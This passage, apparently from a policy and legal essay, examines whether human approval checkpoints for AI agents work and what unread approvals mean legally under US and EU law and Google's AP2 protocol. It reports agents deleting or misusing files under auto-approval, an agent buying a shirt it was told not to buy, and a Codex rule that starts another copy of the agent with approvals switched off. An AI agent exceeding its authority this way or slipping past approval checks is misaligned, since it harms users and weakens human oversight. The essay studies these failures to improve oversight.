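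Those doubts apply more to the size of the decline than to whether it happened. Even the early testers, who had seen few requests, missed five of every six dangerous commands. Having nothing at stake would make testers less careful, but knowing that someone is evaluating them should make them more careful than usual.

Ordinary usage data is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% in its earlier engineering article. That rate would be sensible if 97% of the commands were harmless, and most of them probably were. The company compares it with Claude's plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. Users often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage with requests that arrive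 rarely, cover something they care about, and are written in ordinary language.

Many users also turn off some or all of the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned on the mode that bypasses permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

People who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions, which showed that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Interrupting the agent may work well for programming, where someone can stop a long task halfway and often undo the damage, but it works badly for a purchase, which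 takes a single click to complete.

A shopper who approves two orders a week would take about six months to reach 50 requests, so the steep decline that Anthropic measured within a session may not apply to shopping. But an agent that handles a whole inbox could make 50 requests in one morning.

### What users report about themselves

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents to develop software, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Asked how they handle requests, 47.7% chose "read carefully", 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

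These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect the last one is too low because they recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which probably brought in people with strong views about permissions. Nearly half of the respondents believe they read carefully, yet only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous command. The samples differ, so the gap can't show that the respondents misjudged themselves, but it is a good reason not to treat a user's claim to "always check" as proof.

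The survey shows that people read some requests more carefully than others. More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they did not expect. Interviewees said routine requests had the opposite effect. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. Another approved things without much thought when rushing to finish something.

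Salerno and colleagues conclude that a provider shouldn't treat repeated approvals as proof that the user wants the agent to stop asking, because the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. This matters well beyond programming. An agent that learned from those approvals could be learning from decisions the user made with little care.

### Incidents in which people could have stepped in

Researchers plant the dangerous action in experiments, so the results can't show how often people's failure to review requests leads to real losses. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of these, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The rest described attacks shown to be possible or weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

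User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the actions went through on automatic approval, for instance because the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. These counts overlap, and a report can also involve mistakes by the model or gaps in the surrounding software, both more common causes than the user.

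The uninformative requests have the same weakness as the short description in the ledger experiment. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Reading these requests more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because a user can read every word and still not know what will happen.

Nobody knows how many bad actions users stopped over the same period, because people rarely post about harm they avoided, so the 105 can't be turned into a failure rate. The reports do suggest that much of the harm from fatigue comes from people turning the requests off. Zhong and colleagues write that users accept the risk because the alternative is hundreds of requests per session. Some products offered little in between. Until April 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex offered either frequent approvals or full access. *Auto-review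 of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains this choice and describes the automatic reviewer that OpenAI then added.

### Older lessons from warnings and consent boxes

These findings are consistent with computer security research that predates AI agents, and the ledger paper cites three such studies. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) ran a field experiment on consent dialogs and found that people accept a dialog out of habit when it looks like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) studied Android's app-installation permission screens and found that few users paid attention to or understood them. Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied browser security warnings in the field and found that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

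The last finding is the most useful one for agents because it shows that people don't click through everything regardless of what they see. Users will probably click through an approval request that looks like a cookie banner. They are more likely to read one that names the payee, the amount and the unusual part of the transaction, which fits the results of the ledger experiment.

Agent requests can depend on earlier steps that the user never watched, which was rarely a problem with those older screens. A browser warning concerns the page the user is about to open. In the invoice example, the decisive fact lies in an earlier step, so even an excellent design fails if the software hasn't kept track of that step.

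### Asking sooner, and watching the screen

Operator's instructions told it not to ask before intermediate steps, which is good advice if the only aim is to prevent harm with as few requests as possible. But it makes early mistakes more work to fix. If each step of a 20-step task has a 3% chance of going wrong, only about 54% of tasks will finish without an error, and a user who checks only at the end has to find the bad step and have the agent redo everything after it.

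Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people using an AI agent. When a result was wrong, participants typically went back through the agent's history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work. Seven of the eight disliked being able to confirm only at the end. The researchers then built a mathematical model that places checks to minimize total expected time, weighing the time each check takes against the work an unnoticed error would waste.

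An experiment with 48 people compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end, and each person tried both. Participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. People seem to resent only the interruptions that don't save them time.

The experiment measured time and preference, and its participants' job was to monitor the agent and repair its mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people who confirm a travel plan mid-task read the final payment request more closely or less closely. An early check might help by leaving less to inspect at the end, or it might add another request that people approve without reading.

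The other alternative is to watch the agent work, which OpenAI required on some sites through watch mode. The ledger paper summarizes a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues of people overseeing agents that operate screens. Their oversight helped avoid manipulative page designs, but it also increased mental effort and caused attentional tunneling, in which a person fixes on one part of a display and misses the rest. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster also raised their false confidence.

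### From asking to stopping

A checkpoint stops a bad action only if the agent asks and the user refuses. In OpenAI's tests, the first Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The volunteers who saw a short description, the version closest to an ordinary approval request, refused 45% of the unsafe actions. Multiplying these two rates gives 0.92 × 0.45 = 0.41.

So out of 100 bad actions, the checkpoint would stop about 41. Eight would go ahead because the agent never asked, and about 51 would go ahead with the user's approval on record. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%, which would let about 10 of the 100 through.

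The calculation is an illustration, because its two numbers come from different settings. OpenAI tested the agent on tasks such as purchases and emails. The volunteers judged planted violations, two thirds of which depended on earlier steps and were harder to spot than a wrong name in the "To" line. They also reviewed actions for an imaginary user, whereas real shoppers know what they asked for and are spending their own money. These differences suggest that 45% is too low for everyday errors, but fatigue and the rarity of real violations suggest that it is too high.

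Multiplying also assumes that users catch the same share of errors no matter which ones the agent asks about. If the agent asks most reliably about obvious errors, users will catch more than 45% of the errors in the requests they see, but both the agent and the users will miss the subtle ones.

Even so, these differences alone don't explain the gap between 41% and 90%. The combined figure is 70% with the ledger's refusal rate of about 76%, and 13% with the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's testers. No group in these experiments came close to the refusal rate of about 98% that OpenAI's estimate implies.

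By the same arithmetic, improving the approval screen would stop more bad actions than making the agent ask more reliably. If users still refused 45% of the bad actions they were asked about, raising the share the agent asks about from 92% to 100% would stop fewer than four more in 100. Keeping that share at 92% and giving users the ledger's screen would stop about 28 more, at the experiment's rates. OpenAI's later models already asked before every payment in its tests, so for purchases nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in what the user sees and does. If an agent reached 100% by sending many more requests, and the extra requests lowered the share of bad actions that users refuse from 45% to 41%, the whole gain would disappear.

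## Whether a court would treat an unread approval as authorization

If a user approves a request without reading it, the provider or merchant will cite the recorded approval in a dispute, and the user will answer that they never read the request. Suppose the user clicked "Approve" while talking to a colleague. The request accurately described the purchase as "Nonrefundable flight to Denver, $412", and the agent bought exactly that ticket.

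A US court would probably treat an unread approval as authorization. This prediction relies on analogy with signed paper and website buttons, because no ruling published by early December 2026 appears to have depended on an AI agent's confirmation step. The closest decision is the Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity, which concerned access to Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that the ruling doesn't protect providers from contract or tort claims. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that websites can still enforce access restrictions by contract.

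### Why not reading is usually no excuse

American courts judge agreement by outward conduct, whatever the person was thinking. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* treats conduct as assent if the person intends the conduct and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may infer assent from it. The traveler meant to press the button, and anyone who presses "Approve" next to a price has reason to know that the other side will take it as assent. The result would be different if the approval window had popped up under the cursor just as the traveler clicked on something else, because the traveler wouldn't have meant to press "Approve."

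Courts have long applied the same rule to signed paper. *Toledo Computing Scale Co. v. Garrison* (1906) quotes the Supreme Court's warning in *Upton v. Tribilcock* that if people could escape contracts by saying they hadn't read what they signed, "contracts would not be worth the paper on which they are written". Lawyers call this the duty to read, although nobody can sue a person for breaching it. *Is There a "Duty to Read"?* (Knapp, 2024) describes it as a presumption that the signer knowingly assented, which the signer can sometimes rebut.

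In *Toth v. Everly Well, Inc* (2024), the First Circuit applied the rule to a mouse click. Joyce Toth bought a home test for food sensitivities and had to create an online account before the lab would process her sample. She ticked a box stating that she had read and accepted the terms and conditions, though she hadn't read them. The terms sent disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. The court treated the tick like a signature and held her to the terms. In *Consumers Who Don't Read "Clickwraps" Are Still Bound By Them*, Goldman (2024) calls this a legal fiction because reasonable consumers don't read such terms.

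The traveler has a weaker excuse than Toth for not reading. Toth's terms were a long agreement with links to three more documents. The approval request was one line, shown only so that the traveler could check it.

### Who needs the approval

A merchant usually doesn't know whether the user read the approval. An airline, for example, never sees it and relies on the account, the saved card and the completed order. It can't tell that the traveler wasn't paying attention, just as it couldn't know about a private spending limit. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a theory under which the approval would matter even less, because anyone who sets an AI program to make contracts offers to deal on whatever terms the program accepts. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, quoted by the firm, objects that vague instructions don't show enough intent to support a contract. An approval naming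 the item and the price removes most of that vagueness, even if the user didn't read it.

The provider needs the approval only when the original instruction doesn't already cover the act. If the user asked for a cheap flight to Denver on that Friday, the instruction probably authorized the $412 ticket, unless the user had reserved the final decision. If the user did reserve it, or if the agent proposed something the user never asked for, such as an airport lounge pass, the provider has little besides the approval to rely on. Most disputes about unread approvals are therefore likely to concern extras, unusual terms and purchases the user had reserved the right to approve.

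### What courts require of an online click

In most of the leading online cases, a customer sues a company, the company replies that the customer accepted terms of service containing an arbitration clause, and the customer denies agreeing to them. The Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network, LLC* (2022) sets out the test that many later decisions use. Two people received unwanted marketing calls after visiting websites that offered gift cards and free samples. Each had pressed a large green "continue" button near two lines of tiny gray text about terms and conditions.

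The court said that unless a company can prove the customer actually knew of the agreement, the website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer must do something that unambiguously shows assent to them. The green button met neither requirement. The court reasoned that a click doesn't mean agreement by itself, so the page has to tell users that clicking will count as agreement.

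Three years later, the Ninth Circuit applied the test strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025). Katherine Chabolla bought a fitness subscription by clicking through three screens that each mentioned the terms of use. On the first, the notice sat below a Facebook sign-up option that she had no reason to look at. On the second, the notice read "By signing up you agree", but the button was labeled "Continue". On the third, the notice read "I agree", but the button was labeled "Redeem now". The majority found that she had not agreed to the terms. Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought three notices and three clicks were enough.

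In the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), customers paid between $1 and $5 to ask an expert a question, and the company enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Some saw an "I agree" box that the company had already ticked. The court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the company had not told customers which action would count as agreement. It noted that the result might have been different if customers had ticked the box themselves. Judge Nelson, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence criticizing the rule it applied. He thought the rule came close to requiring specific wording, and preferred the Second Circuit's approach, which has accepted "I agree" without further explanation.

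National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) finds the same two requirements, notice and a clear act of agreement, in recent rulings from four federal appeals courts. Results still vary considerably with the screen's design. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two cases. In the first, small gray text under big red subscription buttons did not bind a customer. In the second, text directly below a "Calculate" button did, though the court called the question close. In a third case, against the financial app Cleo AI, a trial judge refused to bind users who had pressed "Continue" on a 2019 screen, but bound two of them who later pressed "I agree" on a 2025 screen.

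The most recent of these decisions is the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling of August 31. Customers bought home security equipment by pressing "Place order". The notice about terms was in gray text about half the size of the button's, with a wide gap between the notice and the button. Just above the notice, a warning that the site would save the customer's card was larger, in italics and in navy blue. The judges took this contrast as a sign that the company knew how to attract attention when it wanted to. They ruled that buying the equipment did not bind customers to the arbitration clause.

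SimpliSafe's customers didn't deny buying the equipment, and Chabolla didn't deny taking out a trial. The courts were deciding whether additional terms came with the purchase, so their strictness about fine print is weak evidence of how a court would treat a person who pressed a button beside the item and its price. Approving a request that states both is close to the part of the transaction that nobody disputed.

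The cases matter more for the merchant's other terms. The table shows how the cases apply to four versions of the flight request, each with an "Approve" button.

| What the user saw | Does the click authorize the ticket? | Does it authorize accepting the airline's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" | It adds little to the instruction | No |
| "Nonrefundable flight to Denver, $412" | Yes | Only as an implied step in buying the ticket |
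| The same, plus "By clicking Approve, you buy this ticket and accept the airline's terms" with a clear link | Yes | Probably |
| The same, plus a box the user must tick | Yes | Almost certainly |

Companies that want certainty will want to require both a ticked box and a button press. Massachusetts' highest court enforced terms in *Good v. Uber Technologies* after a rider ticked a box and pressed "Confirm". In *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2025) sees little difference between a one-button subscription page whose terms the Ninth Circuit enforced in August 2025 and the pages that failed in *Chabolla* and *Godun*, and advises companies to require two clicks. That is good advice for a single sign-up page, but if an agent asks for approval many times a day, an extra tick each time would make the record of consent look stronger and probably make users read less.

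### When only the agent saw the merchant's page

In the online cases, courts ask what a reasonably prudent internet user would have noticed. When an AI agent makes the purchase, only the software sees the airline's checkout page, and it may have no trouble reading small gray text. If the provider is the user's legal agent, section 5.03 of the Restatement of Agency generally imputes to the user the facts the provider knows that matter to its duties. A buried notice could then bind someone who shopped through an AI agent, although it wouldn't have bound the same person shopping alone.

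A court has good reasons to resist that result. The website's owner designed the page for people, and the test puts the burden on the owner to make its terms noticeable. The airline would benefit unfairly if the terms on a badly designed page became enforceable because a machine read them. The court in *Dye v. Tamko*, the shingles case discussed earlier, did bind homeowners to terms that only their roofers had a chance to read, but the manufacturer had printed those terms on the packaging, where the roofers could easily see them.

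The kind of purchase matters too. Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* (2025) reports a ruling that a shopper who used guest checkout for a single clothing order had inadequate notice of the store's terms. A one-time buyer has less reason to look for terms than someone opening an account, who expects rules for a continuing relationship. When an agent checks out as a guest, the merchant may be able to enforce the sale but not its terms.

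Patel recommends that companies decide in advance whether the initial settings, the approval, the automated click or the payment counts as the user's assent. Patel also recommends saving the merchant's terms as they stood at that moment, because otherwise nobody may be able to reconstruct what the user supposedly accepted.

### Arguments for a user who clicked by reflex

A user who admits clicking "approve" can still argue that the click shouldn't count as authorization. The argument is easiest to make when the request was hard to see, for instance if the price appeared in pale text that the user had to scroll down to read. This argument, called inadequate notice, works against the provider because the provider designed the approval window. The airline had no control over that window, so it shouldn't lose the sale because of how the provider displayed the price.

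Vague requests raise a related problem. In *Chabolla* the judges refused to guess what "Continue" meant, and a user who approved "Allow this action?" can ask a court not to guess either. Even if the user had read the request, they would not have learned what the action was. This argument, too, works mainly against the provider.

A user would have difficulty basing a legal argument on the number of requests alone. They could say that a reasonably prudent person doesn't read the fiftieth request of the morning, but courts know that reasonable people don't read terms of service and enforce them anyway if the notice was good enough. The user would probably have to argue unconscionability, which usually requires both an unfair process and a harsh term. Fatigue might make the process unfair, but an ordinary fare at the market price isn't a harsh term. The argument is stronger against a term that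 makes the user pay for every mistake the agent makes.

Against a merchant, the user can rely on Patel's point that only the agent went through the checkout. The merchant could reply that the user chose to stay out of the checkout, and the user would still have to show that the merchant's term was seriously one-sided.

The best argument against treating an unread approval as authorization is that the provider knew its users had stopped reading. Actual authority depends on what the provider reasonably believes the user wants. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, about 95% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests approved a plainly dangerous command, so an approval at that stage is very weak evidence of what the user wants. A provider with such figures about its own product would struggle to say that an approval given after dozens of requests convinced it that the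 user wanted an unrequested $2,000 purchase.

The provider could reasonably reply that it asked a clear question, the user was free to say no, and a statistic about other people doesn't prove what this user was doing. A rule that discounted approvals whenever the provider had studied them would also discourage providers from studying them. I expect a court would want evidence about the particular click, which the provider's own logs may contain. An approval that arrived half a second after a six-line request is strong evidence that the user didn't read it.

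None of this affects a merchant that knew nothing about the user's habits, but it could affect one that runs its own shopping agent and keeps the same logs. Section 211 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* gives a user some help against such a merchant. A term in a standard form isn't part of the contract if the company has reason to believe the customer wouldn't have accepted the form knowing the term was in it. This rule can remove a surprising condition, but it wouldn't undo a purchase whose price was on the screen.

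### When the design produced the reflex

A user may also claim that the provider designed the screen to get users to approve. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, to purchases people didn't mean to make. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases children made inside apps. The FTC had alleged that Apple didn't tell parents that entering a password for one purchase allowed more purchases for 15 minutes. In 2023 the FTC finalized an order requiring Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, to pay $245 million. The agency said that the game's confusing button layout let players buy things with a single accidental press.

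Both cases settled, so no court ruled on the theory, but in 2016 a federal judge held Amazon liable for billing customers for in-app purchases without their informed consent. These cases suggest that an agent's provider should avoid designs such as a bright "Approve" beside a barely visible "Cancel", or a request that keeps returning after a refusal. A plain request that users approve out of habit is different, and habit alone probably doesn't make a screen deceptive. A regulator could still call it unfair if the provider knew of substantial losses that users couldn't reasonably avoid.

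Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so users would have to sue under state consumer protection statutes. The natural defendant is the company that designed the screen, because an airline that received an ordinary order did nothing deceptive.

European law expressly bans some of these designs. Rida points to the Digital Services Act, which forbids interfaces that materially impair a person's ability to make a free and informed choice. That ban covers online platforms, which store and publicly distribute their users' content, so a company that only provides an agent may fall outside it. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices covers any trader dealing with consumers. Rida also argues that courts should keep judging these designs by their effect on an ordinary person, and not expect more of consumers because software is helping them.

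### Subscriptions and express informed consent

US law requires more than an ordinary click for online subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 federal statute, covers sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to further charges, such as a free trial that becomes a paid plan. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's "express informed consent" before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

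Suppose an agent shows a user the request "$5 now, then $46 a month until you cancel" before signing them up for a service like JustAnswer, and the user approves without reading it. ROSCA regulates what the seller discloses and what it obtains from the customer, but its text doesn't require the seller to prove that the customer read the disclosure. Under the FTC's 2021 policy statement on these sales, sellers should get unambiguous consent to the recurring charge, separately from the rest of the transaction. A clear request about the monthly charge alone, followed by a click, would probably be enough.

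The seller has the duty to obtain informed consent, but it never showed the user anything. Its disclosure went to the agent, and the user's approval went to the provider. A cautious seller would want a record that a person saw and approved the recurring price. Without one, it would have to argue that the agent's click was the customer's informed consent, which is difficult when the customer saw neither the page nor the recurring price. A user who approved only "Sign up, $5" would have a strong case that they never gave informed consent to the monthly charge.

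The order of the checkout steps could also cause legal trouble. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting shoppers' billing details before disclosing the terms of its Prime membership. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement days later. A seller whose renewal terms appear on the last page could face the same problem if an agent enters the card details early in the checkout.

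The FTC tried to go further with a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. ROSCA remains in force, but customers can't sue under it because Congress left enforcement to the FTC and the states. They rely instead on state laws such as California's Automatic Renewal Law, one of the statutes Chabolla invoked. Since July 2025 that law has required sellers to obtain express affirmative consent to the renewal terms themselves. Neither statute applies to a one-off purchase like the Denver flight.

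### Europe's order button

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, an online trader must make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge, when they order, that they are taking on an obligation to pay. If they order by pressing a button, it must be labelled only with the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If the trader doesn't meet these requirements, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

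In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on an order button count in deciding whether it conveys an obligation to pay, however clear the rest of the page may be. A customer had reserved four double rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button whose German label meant "complete booking", then never arrived, and the hotel demanded €2,240. The court left the German judge to decide whether "booking" by itself conveys an obligation to pay. In *Conny* (2024), the court applied the rule to an order in which payment depended on a later event. A button for "buy this ticket if the fare drops below €400" would presumably also need to convey the obligation to pay.

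Under the rule, it doesn't matter whether the consumer read the button. Someone who presses "Buy now" absentmindedly is in the same position as someone who thought about it for an hour. The rule applies most clearly to agent purchases when the user places the order by clicking a button in the agent's own window. In that case, a button marked only "Approve" or "Continue" would be a serious risk for the seller, even if the price appeared directly above it.

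The law is much less clear when the agent presses a correctly labeled button on the merchant's site. If the software's click counts as the consumer's own, the merchant has complied. But the directive requires the consumer to acknowledge the obligation, and the only button the consumer pressed said "Approve". The merchant could fairly argue that it did everything the directive required and couldn't know that no person was looking. The consumer could reply that the warning was meant for a person and never reached one. The Court of Justice has not decided the question. Agent providers could avoid the problem by putting the required words on their own approval button.

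The rule covers plane tickets, although most of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport. For most goods, European consumers have an easier remedy, which is to withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 19, 2026, traders have had to offer an online function for doing so. A shopper in Lyon who approved the wrong coffee grinder without reading the confirmation can send it back. The right doesn't extend to flights, perishable food or hotel rooms for specific dates, and US law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

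### Where a person's review has to be real

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that the article still applies if human involvement is only a token gesture. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant information.

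The Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman on how likely she was to repay her debts, and a lender had refused her a loan after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

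Article 22 offers little to a user who buys a flight for themselves, because it protects people from decisions that organizations make about them, and this user chose both the trip and the tool. Even if a court saw the purchase as the provider's automated decision about the user, the exceptions for contracts and explicit consent would probably cover it.

The article matters when the decision is about someone else. Suppose a letting company's agent ranks 40 applicants for an apartment and asks an employee, "Send rejections to these 39?" The employee clicks "Approve" without opening a single application. As between the company and the provider, the click authorizes the emails. For the applicants, it is very unlikely to count as human involvement, and the company would have to justify the rejections as automated decisions. The same unread click can be a valid authorization and a worthless review.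 (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state more directly when automated decisions are allowed.)

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing reflexive approval by name. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard the system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A checkpoint where people approve requests without reading them would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

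The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, but not shopping. Article 14's human oversight requirements would therefore generally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that buys office supplies. These requirements were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses to as late as December 2027. A breach can lead to fines, but Article 14 does not address whether a contract made through the system binds anyone.

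## Approvals given in advance or by another model

The traveler who clicked "Approve" without reading at least decided on one ticket at one price. Many agents can now act without such a specific decision. A user can approve a purchase months before it happens, sign limits for the agent to shop within, or let a second AI model answer the agent's requests for approval.

### Buying when the price falls

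Amazon's shopping assistant can place an order by itself once a product reaches a price the customer has named. According to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, the customer opens the product's page and asks the assistant to buy the item at, say, $25 or 30% off. The assistant then asks the customer to confirm the price details and tick a box labeled "Auto Buy".

After that, according to Chain Store Age, the assistant checks the price frequently and orders with the customer's default card and address. It notifies the customer, who can cancel for free within 24 hours. An unused request stays active for six months. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) lists Auto-Buy among the tools in Alexa for Shopping, along with a more cautious tool that can fill a cart for the customer to review before checkout.

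Unlike an approval of "Flight, $412", which covers an act about to happen, ticking "Auto Buy" approves an order that may never happen, and software determines whether the conditions are right. Amazon keeps those conditions simple, and Danny Deal Guru's *Amazon’s New Auto Buy Feature Automates Your Orders Based on Target Prices* reports that each request covers one unit of one item. An order that meets the target price is therefore about as clearly authorized as one the customer places by hand. Because Amazon is also the store, it knows the target and couldn't claim to have reasonably believed that the customer would pay more.

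An approval given in advance can also become outdated. Suppose a customer asks Amazon in June to buy a pair of dumbbells if the price drops to $25, receives a pair as a gift in August, and the price drops in November. Amazon can't know about the gift, so its authority continues and the order stands. If the customer had instead bought the same dumbbells on Amazon in August, the company's records would show it. The customer could then argue that Amazon should have asked again, though Amazon could answer that some people want two pairs.

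The total spent can also surprise customers. A customer can have up to 200 requests active at once. Thirty requests averaging $40 could add up to $1,200 on one sale day, with every order within its limit but the sum never approved. A customer asked to approve each order would probably notice the spending by the fifth.

The 24-hour window reduces both problems, but a customer who misses the Auto Buy notification still buys the dumbbells, whereas ignoring a request at a checkpoint would prevent the purchase.

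### How far "always allow" reaches

Amazon's standing approval specifies a product and a price, while others specify only a tool. OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks permission to use an app on the user's Mac, but the user can choose "Always allow" so that it won't ask about that app again. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that users can send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate apps while the Mac's screen is off. A standing approval may then be the only permission the user ever gives for that app.

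A user who chose "Always allow" for an email app so that Codex could find an invoice has not asked it to write to customers. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, the 1958 predecessor of the current one, states the traditional rule in section 37 that general words cover only acts connected with the business that the authority mainly concerns. "Always allow" therefore lets Codex use the app, but only for what the task calls for. OpenAI seems to expect problems here, because it advises users to stay present when a task involves payments, accounts or security settings, and warns that websites may treat clicks the user approved as coming from the user's account.

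Programmers can also write rules that let Codex run any command starting with certain words. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for the command that runs a project's tests. Trębacz and colleagues looked at how OpenAI's own staff use Codex and found that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". This rule lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write and run its own Python programs. One configuration file contained a rule allowing a command that starts another copy of Codex with approvals switched off.

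Taken literally, such a rule would cover deleting a year of work. The earlier argument for reading vague approvals against the provider is weaker here, because the user wrote the words. The user's better argument is that OpenAI knows people write broader rules than they need, so it can't reasonably assume they want everything a rule allows.

A standing approval can also remain in effect after the user's wishes change. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an access token issued when the user connected it to the store weeks earlier. Between the user and the provider, the later and more specific instruction takes precedence, but the store receives only a valid token.

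### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that an order includes the user's limits. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2 covers purchases made with the user present or away.

The protocol uses two digitally signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. The user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on fixed code with no language model handling what passes through it. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the sequence, which for the $94.60 coffee grinder and a user who is present would go like this:

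1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant sends back a signed description of the order.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, checks the user's identity (with a face scan, for example) and signs them once the user consents.
4. The company that holds the user's card details, called the credential provider, checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the purchase. It may involve the card network.
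5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with the cart as it now stands and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

Both mandates are tied to a hash of the merchant's order, a short code that changes if anything in the order changes. If the grinder's price rises to $99 after the user signs, the mandates no longer match the order. European dynamic linking similarly ties the user's approval to the amount and the payee. AP2's link covers whatever the merchant put in the order, which could include a no-returns condition.

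If the user will be away, the trusted surface asks them to sign "open" mandates, which set limits but don't include a finished order. For example, the mandates might allow one burr grinder for under $100. After the user leaves, the agent finds a grinder and signs the finished mandates with its own key.

| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished order and payment | Limits on the order and payment |
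| Whose key signs the finished mandates | The user's, or the provider's on the user's behalf | The agent's |
| What the merchant receives | Checkout mandate and payment token | The same, plus the open checkout mandate |
| What the credential provider receives, and sometimes the card network | Payment mandate | The same, plus the open payment mandate |

The merchant and the credential provider each check the finished mandate against the limits, and the agent shows each of them only the limits it needs for that check. If either can't tell whether a limit has been met, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order. The agent may not submit a second order under an open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which compares well with Amazon's six months.

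### What a mandate proves

A user who signs the finished order has expressly authorized that order, and the hash makes the record much better evidence than a logged click followed by a purchase a minute later. When the user is away, the open mandate is the user's only manifestation of assent, because the agent's signature on the finished order shows only what the software chose.

The open mandate changes the merchant's position by letting it see the kind of limits that Instacart couldn't. The mandate can include only some limits, because AP2 requires each type to have a fixed format and a method for checking it. "Under $100" fits easily, but "good value" and "nothing too noisy" remain only in the conversation between the user and the provider.

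Who signs the mandate also matters. AP2 allows the provider to sign with its own key on the user's behalf, in which case the merchant relies on a list of providers it trusts. Like a "user confirmed" flag, a mandate signed this way is only the provider's statement that the user agreed. A signature from a key on the user's phone is far better evidence that the user personally agreed.

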